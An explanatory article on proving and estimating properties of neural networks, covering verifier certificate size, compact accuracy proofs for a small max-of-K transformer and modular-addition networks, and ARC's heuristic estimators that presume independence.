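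These formulas can take up "tens or hundreds of MB" each. The networks in the main experiments had up to 14 layers, with 50 neurons in each hidden layer. Those that classified images had 784 or 3,072 inputs, which gives roughly 40,000 to 190,000 parameters, or less than one megabyte at four bytes each. A 100-megabyte formula is therefore more than a hundred times the size of the network, although it covers only one label in one region of the input space. Other experiments used networks with 200 neurons per layer, which would still fit in about five megabytes.

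VeriX, an older tool, lists which pixels have to keep their values for the label to stay the same. Its explanations take up a few kilobytes. Bassan and colleagues look for the smallest such list. These explanations are short because they only identify the sufficient pixels. A verifier still has to prove that those pixels are sufficient, and the proof can be far longer than the list.

The megabyte-sized formulas are more informative than the lists because they can describe how pixels depend on one another and usually cover more inputs. But a larger formula isn't always more general. Kolárik and colleagues compared a version of their method that considers both states of every neuron with one that fixes nearly every neuron in the state it has for the original picture. The first version generally produced larger formulas on image tasks, but for the three handwritten digits the paper shows, the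 second version's formulas allowed larger changes to the picture.

### Why the number of cases sets the size

Proofs from a verifier grow long because the verifier has to settle many cases, even if the claim holds for a simple reason. For example, a network that adds up the outputs of 20 copies of the two-neuron example, each with its own two inputs, has 120 weights. Each copy contributes at most 2, so the total is at most 40. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the total stays below 40.1, and can only split on single neurons and use the linear bounds described above. If even one copy is undecided, the bound for that copy is 3 and the total bound is 41, so every leaf has to settle all 20 copies. Each copy has three cases, so the tree needs at least 3²⁰ leaves, or about 3.5 billion.

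A much shorter proof shows separately that each copy contributes at most 2, using three cases per copy, and then adds the 20 bounds, for a total of 60 cases. Both proofs establish the same claim about the same weights, but the short one uses the fact that the copies don't share any inputs. A verifier that doesn't check for this will produce a proof millions of times longer.

The way a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify claims about it. Relusplitter, a tool in the 2026 competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided neurons. A claim that was true of the original network is still true for the same reasons, but it becomes harder to verify.

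Verifiers cannot guarantee that a certificate will be roughly the size of the network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

Researchers are trying to make the trees smaller. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that the certificate copies the verifier's search, so it can contain unnecessary splits. One approach is to prune the certificate afterwards. Another is to have the verifier record each combination of neuron states it finds impossible and skip every later case that includes it. Isac and colleagues suggested using their witnesses for this, and *PICID* (2025) develops the idea. Bassan and colleagues instead merge neurons that behave alike and keep track of the error this introduces.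 They can then prove on the smaller network that a set of pixels is sufficient, and the result carries over to the original. If the smaller network is too crude for the proof to work, they add neurons back and try again.

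## Accuracy proofs for small transformers

A verifier's certificate grows long when the verifier handles many similar cases separately. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid this by working out how a small transformer solves its task and using that knowledge to merge cases. Each of their proofs gives a lower bound on a network's average accuracy over all possible inputs.

The task, max-of-K, is to output the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. In the main experiments K is 4, the largest value for which the brute-force proof was feasible. The researchers trained 151 copies of the network from different random seeds. Each copy was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of the 16.8 million possible, and training took less than an hour on one processor. Their average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92 per cent.

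### How the network finds the largest number

The network has 8,320 weights. It represents each of the 64 numbers as a vector of 32 weights and adds another vector for the number's position in the sequence. It then performs one round of attention, in which the last position collects information from all K positions. The attention circuit, or QK circuit, determines how much attention each position gets. The output circuit, or OV circuit, turns the number at each position into 64 scores, one for each possible answer. A direct path adds scores that depend only on the last number. The network's answer is the one with the highest total score.

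There is no hidden ReLU layer, so anyone can multiply out the weight matrices in each part and get a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. Apart from some small terms that depend on position, the score for answer j is

$$\text{score}(j) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i\, C(t_i, j) + D(t_K, j), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{S(t_K,\,t_i)}}{\sum_m e^{S(t_K,\,t_m)}}$$

where t₁ to t_K are the numbers in the sequence, S is the attention table, C is the output table and D is the table for the direct path. The attention weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1.

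The researchers studied these tables in one network and then confirmed the pattern in all 151. The attention score S hardly depends on the last number, and it rises by about 1.24 when the attended number increases by 1. Because the scores are exponents, each such increase multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 50, 53, 20, the number 53 gets about 41 times as much attention as 50, and about 98 per cent of the total. The output circuit then copies 53, because the highest score in the table's row for 53 is for the answer 53. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one sequence in 7,000.

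Position makes almost no difference to accuracy. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention circuit that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

### Running every sequence

The computation required for the brute-force proof grows in proportion to v^(K+1)Kd, where v is the number of possible values and d is the length of the vectors.

Gross and colleagues estimate that the proof takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations for K = 4, or about 8 million per sequence. That looks too high for such a small network. Passing four numbers through it should take about 65,000 operations, which would make the total about 2⁴⁰. The other proofs take far fewer operations than either estimate.

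### Grouping sequences by three numbers

Gross told Filan that he began each proof by setting a limit on the number of steps, such as v³, and then looked for the most informative way to split the inputs into cases within that limit. The cubic proof splits the inputs by their largest number, their last number and one other number.

The proof relies on sequences that contain at most three different numbers, which Gross and colleagues call pure sequences. For the sequence 50, 12, 33, 20, the related pure sequences keep the largest number and the last number, and fill the other places with copies of one of the remaining numbers, as in 50, 12, 12, 20 or 50, 33, 33, 20. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the related pure sequences, it is also right on the original. Roughly, a mixture of 12s and 33s can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone.

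This argument works because attention produces a weighted average, which is most extreme when all the weight is on an extreme item. The proof has to keep each attention weight tied to the number that produces it. If the weights could vary freely, the worst case would give no attention to the largest number, and the proven accuracy would be zero.

The proof handles the order of the numbers by assuming the worst possible effect of position, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because position hardly matters. That leaves on the order of v³K combinations to check. Each takes about K steps, so the number of operations grows as v³K². For K = 4, the proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

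According to Gross, the cubic proof uses only one fact from the interpretation, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and treats everything else as error.

### A sub-cubic proof

A proof that uses less than v³ computation can't check every combination of largest, last and third number. The sub-cubic proof assumes the worst case for the third number without checking each value, provided that the third number is far enough below the largest.

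Numbers close to the largest are the difficult ones. In the network the researchers studied most closely, attention to the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of any other. Attention to a smaller number can put a wrong answer ahead by about 43 points. If that number is just one below the largest, it gets about a third as much attention, so the 43 points shrink to about 13, enough to overturn a lead of 7. If it is three below, they shrink to only about 1.

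The proof therefore stores a table of gaps. For each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers, the table gives the minimum gap between the largest number and the smaller ones that guarantees a correct answer. If any smaller number is closer to the largest than this, the proof counts the sequence as wrong. The gaps are usually between 1 and 5, and for that network the proof counts about 6.9 per cent of sequences as wrong for this reason.

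The gap table needs about 6,300 entries, somewhat fewer than the network has weights. The obvious way to find the gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the checker only has to confirm that the gaps work.

The proof also has to add up contributions from different tables, whose worst entries may never occur together, as in the pairwise scoring model. Suppose one contribution is 5 when the largest number is even and −5 when it is odd, and another is the reverse. Their sum is always zero, but their separate minimums add up to −10. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the part of one contribution that depends on the shared number into the other before taking minimums. This raises the average proven accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of computation.

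The total cost grows as v²K² + v²d, or about 2²¹ operations for K = 4. The researchers reused the same proofs on networks trained for longer sequences:

| K | True accuracy | Cubic proof | Sub-cubic proof | Operations (brute force / cubic / sub-cubic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.92% | 95.3% | 70.2% | 2⁴⁷ / 2²⁵ / 2²¹ |
| 5 | 99.90% | 94.1% | 70.5% | 2⁵⁴ / 2²⁶ / 2²² |
| 10 | 99.88% | 91.4% | 67.4% | 2⁸⁶ / 2²⁸ / 2²³ |
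| 20 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% | 2¹⁴⁸ / 2²⁹ / 2²⁴ |

For K above 4, the true accuracy is estimated from sampled sequences. At K = 20, where running every sequence is infeasible, the cubic proof takes less than two minutes. This is strong evidence that even a little understanding of a network can keep the computation needed for a proof from growing exponentially with input length.

These proofs work case by case, and each shows that the network is right on every sequence in the cases it accepts. The same calculation therefore also bounds the network's accuracy under any other distribution over the same sequences, although the bound will be poor if the likely sequences fall in cases that the proof did not accept.

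The proofs are not yet fully machine-checkable. A computer calculates the bound, but the proof that the calculation is valid for any weights was written by hand, and the paper only sketches this proof for the sub-cubic program. Gross says that a proof assistant could handle this part. The theorems also treat the weights as exact real numbers, and the researchers left rounding errors for future work.

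### Does understanding make proofs shorter and tighter?

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic proofs that combined various shortcuts. Besides the 151 main networks, they tested 604 others with longer sequences, some of which also used numbers up to 127.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" measures how much understanding a proof uses by counting its unexplained dimensions. These are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behavior fully, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. The brute-force proof assumes nothing about that structure, so it leaves 64 scores unexplained for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³.

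Shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions. This correlation is partly built into the measure. It counts the things a proof has to check one by one, and checking them that way also makes the proof longer. Better evidence for a link between proof length and understanding is that the researchers found no way to check the output circuit without multiplying out its matrices, and also couldn't explain how those matrices copy a number.

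The researchers also tested whether more faithful interpretations give tighter bounds. They interpret attention as depending only on the size of the number that receives it. If that were exactly true, the attention table would have rank one, meaning each entry would be the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Any table is a sum of such rank-one pieces, and its singular values measure how strong they are. In these networks the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so the interpretation is very nearly right.

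Networks with a higher ratio between these two values tended to get tighter bounds from the same kind of proof. The trend was clearest in one type of proof, where the ratio accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness in the main networks and 22 to 42 per cent in the other settings. The effect was modest, and a network whose ratio was one standard deviation higher had a bound about 2.6 percentage points closer to its true accuracy.

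Pooling all the strategies reversed the relationship, so proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, because more understanding tightens the bound among proofs of a given kind, but the proofs that use the most understanding are also the shortest, and short proofs have looser bounds.

The paper offers two explanations for the loose bounds. One is that the network can't be compressed without losing something, so a shorter proof will be less exact however good the interpretation is. This is close to the irreducibility objection. The other is that the interpretation is incomplete and a better one would tighten the bounds. A loose bound alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

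### Structureless error

The sub-cubic proof in the table multiplies out the attention circuit's four matrices, which takes about v²d steps. The researchers also looked for a proof that keeps the matrices separate and takes about vd steps, roughly proportional to the number of weights. They calculated the effect of each matrix's strongest patterns exactly and bounded the rest.

The remainder looked like random noise, and its actual effect on attention was small. But a proof has to rule out the possibility that the small errors in the four matrices reinforce one another, a difficulty known as the problem of structureless error.

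Suppose, for example, that every entry in the four leftover matrices is either 0.1 or −0.1. Each entry in their product is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each either 0.0001 or −0.0001. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and a typical entry is about 0.02 in size. If all the terms have the same sign, the entry is about 3.3 in size. A proof that uses only the sizes of the matrix entries has to allow for 3.3, about 180 times the typical size.

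In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, they measured how much the leftover part could change the attention score of one number relative to another. They then compared the true value with several bounds:

| Method | Largest possible change in attention score |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and compare the entries | 1.85 (true value) |
| Bound the rows, at a cost of about vd² | 5.67 |
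| Multiply out the matrices and use the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Bound the rows, at a cost of about vd | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 |

On the same scale, increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 7. An error of 1.85 is about a quarter of that increase, and an error of 97 is about 14 times as large as it, so a proof that uses the bound of 97 can't establish that 50 gets more attention than 37. Replacing the row bound of 5.67 with the bound of 97, which takes less compute, lowered the proven accuracy for this network from 63.5 to 29.3 per cent.

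The method meant to reduce computation saves none in a network this small. All the sub-cubic proofs take between two and four million operations, to the nearest power of two. The method would save time only in a network with many more possible numbers and longer vectors. Even then, the total number of steps would not be proportional to the number of weights, because the output circuit would still take v²d steps.

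Allowing a long, unreadable proof does help with this network. A computer can multiply out the matrices and find that the leftover part changes the scores by at most 1.85, without anyone understanding why the errors cancel. When Filan asked what was wrong with doing that, Gross agreed that it doesn't take much computation, even in large networks. But once there are nonlinear steps between the matrices, the checker also has to consider all the ways those steps might interact, and the work becomes comparable to running the network on every input.

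### Modular addition and group operations

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross studied nonlinear steps. Modular addition is clock arithmetic, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In a simplified version, the network adds the vectors for two numbers, applies a layer of ReLU units and reads off an answer.

As Gross explained the proof to Filan, the network represents each number by its position on circles. The ReLU units work like the narrow boxes used to approximate the area under a curve, so together they approximate an integral. The curve repeats after one full turn of the circle, so the area over one turn is the same wherever the turn starts. Because of this symmetry, the calculation is the same for every answer, except that different units do each part of it. The checker only has to confirm that one approximate area is positive, and the symmetry argument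 covers the other answers.

Running every input through the ReLU layer takes a number of steps proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. Gross says that the proof reduces this to roughly the number of inputs plus the number of weights. With 10,000 of each, that would be 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. A model-sized proof needs this kind of reduction, which shows that nonlinear steps don't always require a checker to try every input.

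But Gross says that the bounds are fairly poor. Some boxes overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and in the trained network these errors mostly cancel. The researchers know which boxes the network uses but not why their errors cancel, so the proof has to allow for the errors adding up.

Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2024) applied the method to group operations, which include modular addition and tasks such as finding the result of two successive reorderings of some objects. They used symmetry to prove that a network with idealised weights always gives the right answer, then bounded the difference between those weights and the trained ones. Bounding the difference involves a lot of tedious matrix calculation, but Gross found that the techniques he had developed for max-of-K worked in exactly the same way for both group operations and modular addition.

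Filan objected that these tasks are unusually symmetric and that language isn't. Gross replied that he uses "symmetry" in a broader sense. A network that generalises at all must treat many inputs alike, and a proof can merge those inputs into one case. For instance, a language model might treat two capitalisations of a word the same way almost everywhere. But he suspects that for the largest current models, most interpretations more complicated than this would make the bound useless.

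### Prospects for larger networks

Gross told Filan that he had wanted to prove things about networks, but this was so difficult that the project became mainly a way to grade interpretations. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs for this because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. Gross contrasts them with causal scrubbing, which tests an interpretation by randomising whatever the interpretation treats as unimportant. An "interpretation" that consists of the whole network passes that test perfectly. It would also give a perfect bound in a proof, but the proof would be as long as a brute-force proof.

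Gross says existing interpretability work does very badly by this standard. He thinks this is partly because a proof requires more than researchers usually try to explain. To prove how a person grows, he says, describing the processes of growth wouldn't be enough. One would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like any poison that could stop them, even one that is lethal in tiny doses.

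Gross also points out that a compact proof has to shorten the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself, and a description larger than the network might make that possible. His example is a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all layers of the first as a combination of "features". A crosscoder can have far more features than a layer of the original network has units, but if only a few are active on any one input, there may be much less to calculate.

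At the time of the 2025 interview, Gross was supervising a project to turn crosscoders into proofs. The proof would calculate the accuracy that the crosscoder's description implies, then bound how far the real network could depart from it. It would check pairs of features instead of individual inputs, so the computation would be roughly that of running the network as many times as the number of features squared. With 10,000 features, that is about 100 million runs, so the proof would save time only on a set of more than about 100 million inputs. The project was four weeks old, and Gross thought the bounds would almost certainly be useless unless there were nearly as many features as inputs. He mainly hoped to learn which features interact in ways that the crosscoder does not capture.

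Despite all this, he said he hadn't found any fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks. He is interested in retraining networks to contain less noise, and in proving what can be proved about the structured parts of a network while using random sampling or heuristic estimates for the rest.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the max-of-K results. It attributes the shorter proofs' looser bounds to the incidental interactions that a proof has to allow for, and argues that it is generally very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of π's decimal expansion in the long run, but nobody has proved it. ARC doesn't expect proofs about large networks to overcome this difficulty. Its heuristic estimate for the four-number transformer roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates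 the error terms instead of bounding them, and comes much closer to the true accuracy.

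## Heuristic estimates that presume independence

A lack of structure can be too hard to prove even when nobody doubts it, as with the digits of π. The Alignment Research Center gives similar examples from other fields, such as a gas spreading through a room in a formal physical model and certain cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input into bits that look random.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is normal in mathematics. Suppose a complicated rule f assigns a 0 or a 1 to every whole number, with no visible pattern and no bias towards either. Consider the claim that for every N above 100, more than one per cent of the first N values are 1s. If the values were fair coin flips, the claim would have about a 4 × 10⁻²⁹ chance of being false. But a proof would apparently have to use some special structure in f, and if f has none, the claim is true and has no proof. They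 think mathematicians have proved so much partly by avoiding subjects where structure is scarce.

ARC therefore gave up soundness. It makes estimates by assuming that structure is absent until someone points it out. Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. In one image network, they found weights connecting one curve-detecting neuron to another in a later layer, and concluded that the first helps activate the second. A proof would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere that cancels the effect, but the researchers assume there is no such neuron because nobody has found one.

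### Twin primes

The presumption of independence is the principle that, if nobody has noticed a relation between events A and B, the best guess for the probability that both happen is P(A) × P(B). For two quantities, the best guess for the average of their product is likewise the product of their averages. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same principle.

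Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes below N. This number grows without limit as N increases, and the same reasoning gives probability 1 to the unproved conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes.

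The estimate changes when someone notices a connection between events it presumed independent. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

The same argument also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. This is false, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues say that the probabilities cover only chance, and not defeasibility, the possibility that someone later points out structure that changes the estimate completely. As an example of chance, the method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none would not be very surprising.

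### An estimator that takes arguments as input

The notation G(Y | Π) stands for the best guess that a heuristic estimator, G, makes about a quantity Y from a set of arguments Π. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Y is the sum of these 20 digits. Before any calculation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess for each is 4.5. If π₁₀₁ is a proof that the digit for √101 is 5, and π₁₀₂ a proof that the digit for √102 is 4, the estimates should be

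$$G(Y \mid \text{no arguments}) = 20 \times 4.5 = 90$$

$$G(Y \mid \pi_{101}) = 5 + 19 \times 4.5 = 90.5$$

$$G(Y \mid \pi_{101}, \pi_{102}) = 5 + 4 + 18 \times 4.5 = 90$$

With all 20 proofs, the estimate reaches the true value, 78. The estimator does not search for arguments, so its accuracy depends on the ones it is given.

The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

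- It returns the right value for a constant.
- Its estimate for a sum is the sum of its estimates for the parts.
- Once someone supplies a proof that a quantity is not negative, no further argument can make the estimate negative.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- It presumes independence unless an argument gives a reason not to.

These conditions rule out some natural ideas, such as always estimating a quantity as the midpoint between its best proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing more provable about them. The products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the midpoint estimate is ½ for each, which makes 2 in total. But exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the total must be 1. Presuming independence gives ¼ for each product and the correct total.

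### A circuit with a shared input

Christiano and colleagues suggest studying estimators on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND and OR. Take the circuit

$$(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ AND } x_3)$$

where each input is true half the time, independently of the others. Each inner gate outputs true with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. If the two inner gates are independent, the whole circuit outputs true with probability ¼ × ¼ = 1/16.

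We can now revise the estimate using the argument that both inner gates use x₂. Whenever the first gate outputs true, x₂ is true, so the second gate outputs true exactly when x₃ is true. The estimate becomes ¼ × ½ = 1/8. This is exact, because the circuit outputs true for only one of the eight possible inputs, the one where all three variables are true.

A shared input can also make the first estimate too high. In one of the paper's circuits, two gates with a common input feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Presuming independence gives a 47 per cent probability that the XOR gate outputs 1, but the true probability is 25 per cent because the two gates usually agree.

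The same kind of correction works in circuits with too many inputs to list. Suppose an argument proves that the output is the AND of 40 apparently unrelated values, each true half the time. The estimate is then 2⁻⁴⁰. If a second argument proves that two of those values are almost always equal, the estimate roughly doubles, to 2⁻³⁹.

### Means and covariances in a network layer

The simplest estimator for a neural network is mean propagation, which keeps one number for each value in the network, its estimated average μ. In the linear part of a layer, each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones, so

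$$\mu_k = \sum_i W_{ki}\,\mu_i$$

where W_ki is the weight from old value i to new value k. This step is exact however the old values are related. The presumption of independence comes in at nonlinear steps. When a step multiplies two values a and b, for instance, mean propagation estimates the average of the product as μ_a μ_b. It therefore gives 0 for the average of z² when z follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), although the true average is 1.

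Covariance propagation also keeps a covariance σ_ij for each pair of values, which measures how much they rise and fall together:

$$\sigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[x_i x_j] - \mu_i \mu_j$$

The covariance of a value with itself is its variance. Weighted sums and products follow the rules

$$\sigma_{kl} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} W_{ki}\,W_{lj}\,\sigma_{ij}, \qquad \mu_{ab} = \mu_a\mu_b + \sigma_{ab}$$

Both rules are exact if the covariances that go into them are. But the covariance between the product ab and a third value c depends on how all three vary together, which pairwise covariances don't determine. Christiano and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the three are jointly normal, which gives

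$$\sigma_{ab,c} = \sigma_{ac}\,\mu_b + \sigma_{bc}\,\mu_a$$

One example is the expression (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal inputs. The first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so mean propagation estimates the mean of the product as 0 × 1 = 0. But both factors contain z₂, so their covariance is 1. Covariance propagation adds this covariance and gives the correct mean, 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

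The same method works for ReLU neurons. If the input to a ReLU is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Suppose a layer receives two jointly normal values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with covariance 0.8. One neuron applies ReLU to their sum, and another applies ReLU to their difference. The sum has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, and the difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

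| What the estimate uses | Average output, adding neuron | Average output, subtracting neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | 0 | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Means, variances and the covariance | 0.76 | 0.25 |

The last row is exact here because the inputs are jointly normal. After a ReLU the values are no longer normal, so the later estimates in a deeper network are approximate.

An explanation can be a list of the covariances worth tracking. In the sparse version of the method, an argument π is a set of pairs, and the estimator treats the covariance of every other pair as zero. The computation grows with the size of the circuit plus the length of the list. If a layer of 1,000 neurons connects to another 1,000, there are a million weights between them and about 500,000 pairs of neurons within each layer, so a list of every pair within each layer would be about the size of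 the model. Each layer also has about 166 million groups of three, so a list of all of those would be far larger than the model. Cumulant propagation, which extends the method to groups of three or more values, therefore needs an argument to select the groups that matter.

Leaving pairs out can produce impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z all have mean 0 and variance 1, and the list includes the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z, both 0.9, but not that of X with Z. Setting the missing one to zero gives

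$$\mathbb{E}[(X - 2Y + Z)^2] = 6 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 0 = -1.2$$

But a square can't be negative on average. The error comes from leaving out the covariance between X and Z. If both follow Y closely, they must also be related to each other, and a more sensible guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the result to 0.42. Replacing every negative answer with zero would avoid the contradiction but throw away information, and the estimate for a sum might no longer equal the sum of the estimates. Tracking the covariance of every pair solves the problem, but for larger groups of values, Christiano and colleagues knew of no solution that avoids an exponential slowdown.

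### An estimate for the four-number transformer

ARC also made a heuristic estimate for the four-number transformer, where the cubic proof's bound is about 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy. The estimate approximates the error terms that the proof has to bound.

The error in the earlier example is the sum of 32,768 tiny terms. A proof that uses only the sizes of the terms gives a bound of about 3.3 on the total. If we presume that their signs are independent, our best guess for the total is zero. That estimate would be badly wrong if the signs lined up, though the proof's bound would still hold.

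The Alignment Research Center says the estimates are "much closer to the true accuracy" than the proven bounds. Its post gives no figures and refers to a draft by Gabriel Wu, then a visitor there. The result suggests that the errors in this network mostly don't reinforce one another, but it is weak evidence about larger networks. Brute force also already gives this network's exact accuracy.

Gross and colleagues also suggest that heuristic guarantees about the typical case might get around the problem of structureless error.

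### Comparing proofs and estimates

| | Sound proof | Heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The claim is true if the stated assumptions hold | None; the result is a best guess given the arguments supplied |
| Small, unexplained interactions | The proof allows for their worst combined effect | The estimate presumes that they are unrelated |
| New information | May give a tighter bound but can't make the old one false | May raise or lower the estimate by any amount |
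| Typical failure | The bound is too loose to be useful, or nobody can find a short enough proof | The number is wrong and nothing in the calculation reveals it |

Christiano and colleagues use Fermat's last theorem to show how much an estimate can change. Under this theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, they presume that being a sum of two fourth powers is unrelated to being a fourth power, and estimate a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists. Ruling out solutions in which the larger of a and b is 6 lowers this to 2.3 per cent. Taking into account that any multiple of a solution is also a solution lowers it to 1.4 per cent, and two more corrections raise it to 2.2 per cent. None of these changes would alter anyone's view of whether a solution exists.

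For n = 3, the same method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, and an expected count of about three solutions among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance only about 5 per cent of the time. An algebraic formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution comes from smaller ones in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability drops from 1 to 0.

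But the method can also predict more accurately than an expert. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, while the basic heuristic predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

Presuming independence can give badly wrong estimates of very small probabilities. In another example, 15 balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. Treating the balls as independent gives almost exactly a 50 per cent chance that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds, with a small remaining bias towards the left that shrinks exponentially with time. But if every ball happens to start out moving almost straight up or down the table, the balls may never collide and may all stay on the left for a long time. The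 chance of this after t seconds shrinks only in proportion to 1/t¹⁵, which is much slower than exponential. The 50 per cent estimate is still good, but after a long enough time the estimate of the remaining bias is far too small. One of ARC's aims is to estimate the chance of rare failures in neural networks, which could also depend on an unusual combination of events that nobody has pointed out.

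### Choosing arguments to mislead

The main objection to heuristic estimates is that someone who chooses which arguments to present can push the estimate in whichever direction they like, even if every argument is valid. In the square root example, nine of the 20 digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. Presenting proofs of only those nine digits moves the estimate to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, while presenting proofs of only the other 11, which add up to 18, moves it to 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. The true sum is 78, so both estimates are worse than the original guess of 90.

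This can't happen with proofs of bounds. If someone proves that the sum is at least 60, then it is at least 60, no matter what they left out or why.

The 2022 paper shows that each of several possible remedies can fail. One is to wait for more arguments. A sum of a million terms, each randomly 1 or −1, is typically about 1,000 away from zero. Presenting only the positive terms would push the estimate to about 500,000, and it wouldn't settle until the estimator had been given a large share of all the terms. For some infinite sums, the estimate never settles, even though the true total is finite.

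Another remedy is a debate in which one side argues for a high value and the other for a low one. Suppose a sum has 100 terms equal to 2 and 200 terms equal to −1, so the total is zero. Each argument reveals one term. After 100 turns each, the first debater has added 200 and the second has subtracted 100, so the estimate is 100. The first debater has an advantage because each of its arguments moves the estimate twice as far. The second debater can eventually bring the estimate back to zero by revealing its remaining terms, but in an infinite version of the sum, the estimate goes to infinity.

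A third remedy, using quantities with proven bounds, limits the error that misleading arguments can cause but does not stop the estimate from swinging widely. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that always lies between −1 and 1, for which arguments can push the estimate from near one end of that range to near the other and back forever.

They reply that an estimate can still be reasonable if nobody selected the arguments to mislead. A more complete reasoner would also consider where the arguments came from. If someone was trying to make the estimate as high as possible, for example, their failure to find stronger arguments is itself evidence. An estimator that sees only the arguments can't take this into account.

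They also think the problem is limited to "poorly behaved" quantities. For the number of twin primes below some large N, they expect a good estimator to accept an argument after which further arguments would hardly change its estimate, because a large change would be a major discovery in number theory. They concede that the whole project would be in doubt if selected arguments could prevent convergence for arbitrary quantities. ARC hopes to reach a robust conclusion by searching thoroughly for structure.

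These replies weaken the objection, but accepting them means giving up one of the main advantages of formal proof, which is that anyone can check a proof without knowing anything about who wrote it. People who rely on an estimate need some reason to trust the search that produced its arguments.

### Unpredictable errors

The 2024 paper proposes another condition for a good estimator, that it should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from probability theory. If someone expects that tomorrow's evidence will raise their estimate, they should raise it today. The paper calls the simplest formal version iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

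$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi')$$

In the digit example, the estimate after the first proof is 90.5. The estimator's prediction of its estimate after a second, unread proof should also be 90.5. A related condition, error orthogonality, is that the remaining error should be uncorrelated, by the estimator's own calculation, with any other estimate based on some or all of the same arguments.

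Someone can still mislead an estimator that meets these conditions by choosing which arguments it receives. The estimator in the digit example satisfies iterated estimation, but its estimate still moves to 109.5 if it receives only the high digits. Iterated estimation concerns arguments the estimator has not yet received, whereas the person selecting them already knows what they contain.

Christiano and colleagues also identify two problems with the conditions. An estimator might satisfy them "by fiat", by recognising any question about its own future estimate and returning its current one. They don't know whether this would still work for an estimator that also has to add up estimates correctly and respect proofs. The conditions also give little help in designing an estimator, because even their simplest consequences concern how the estimator behaves on quantities that contain its own code.

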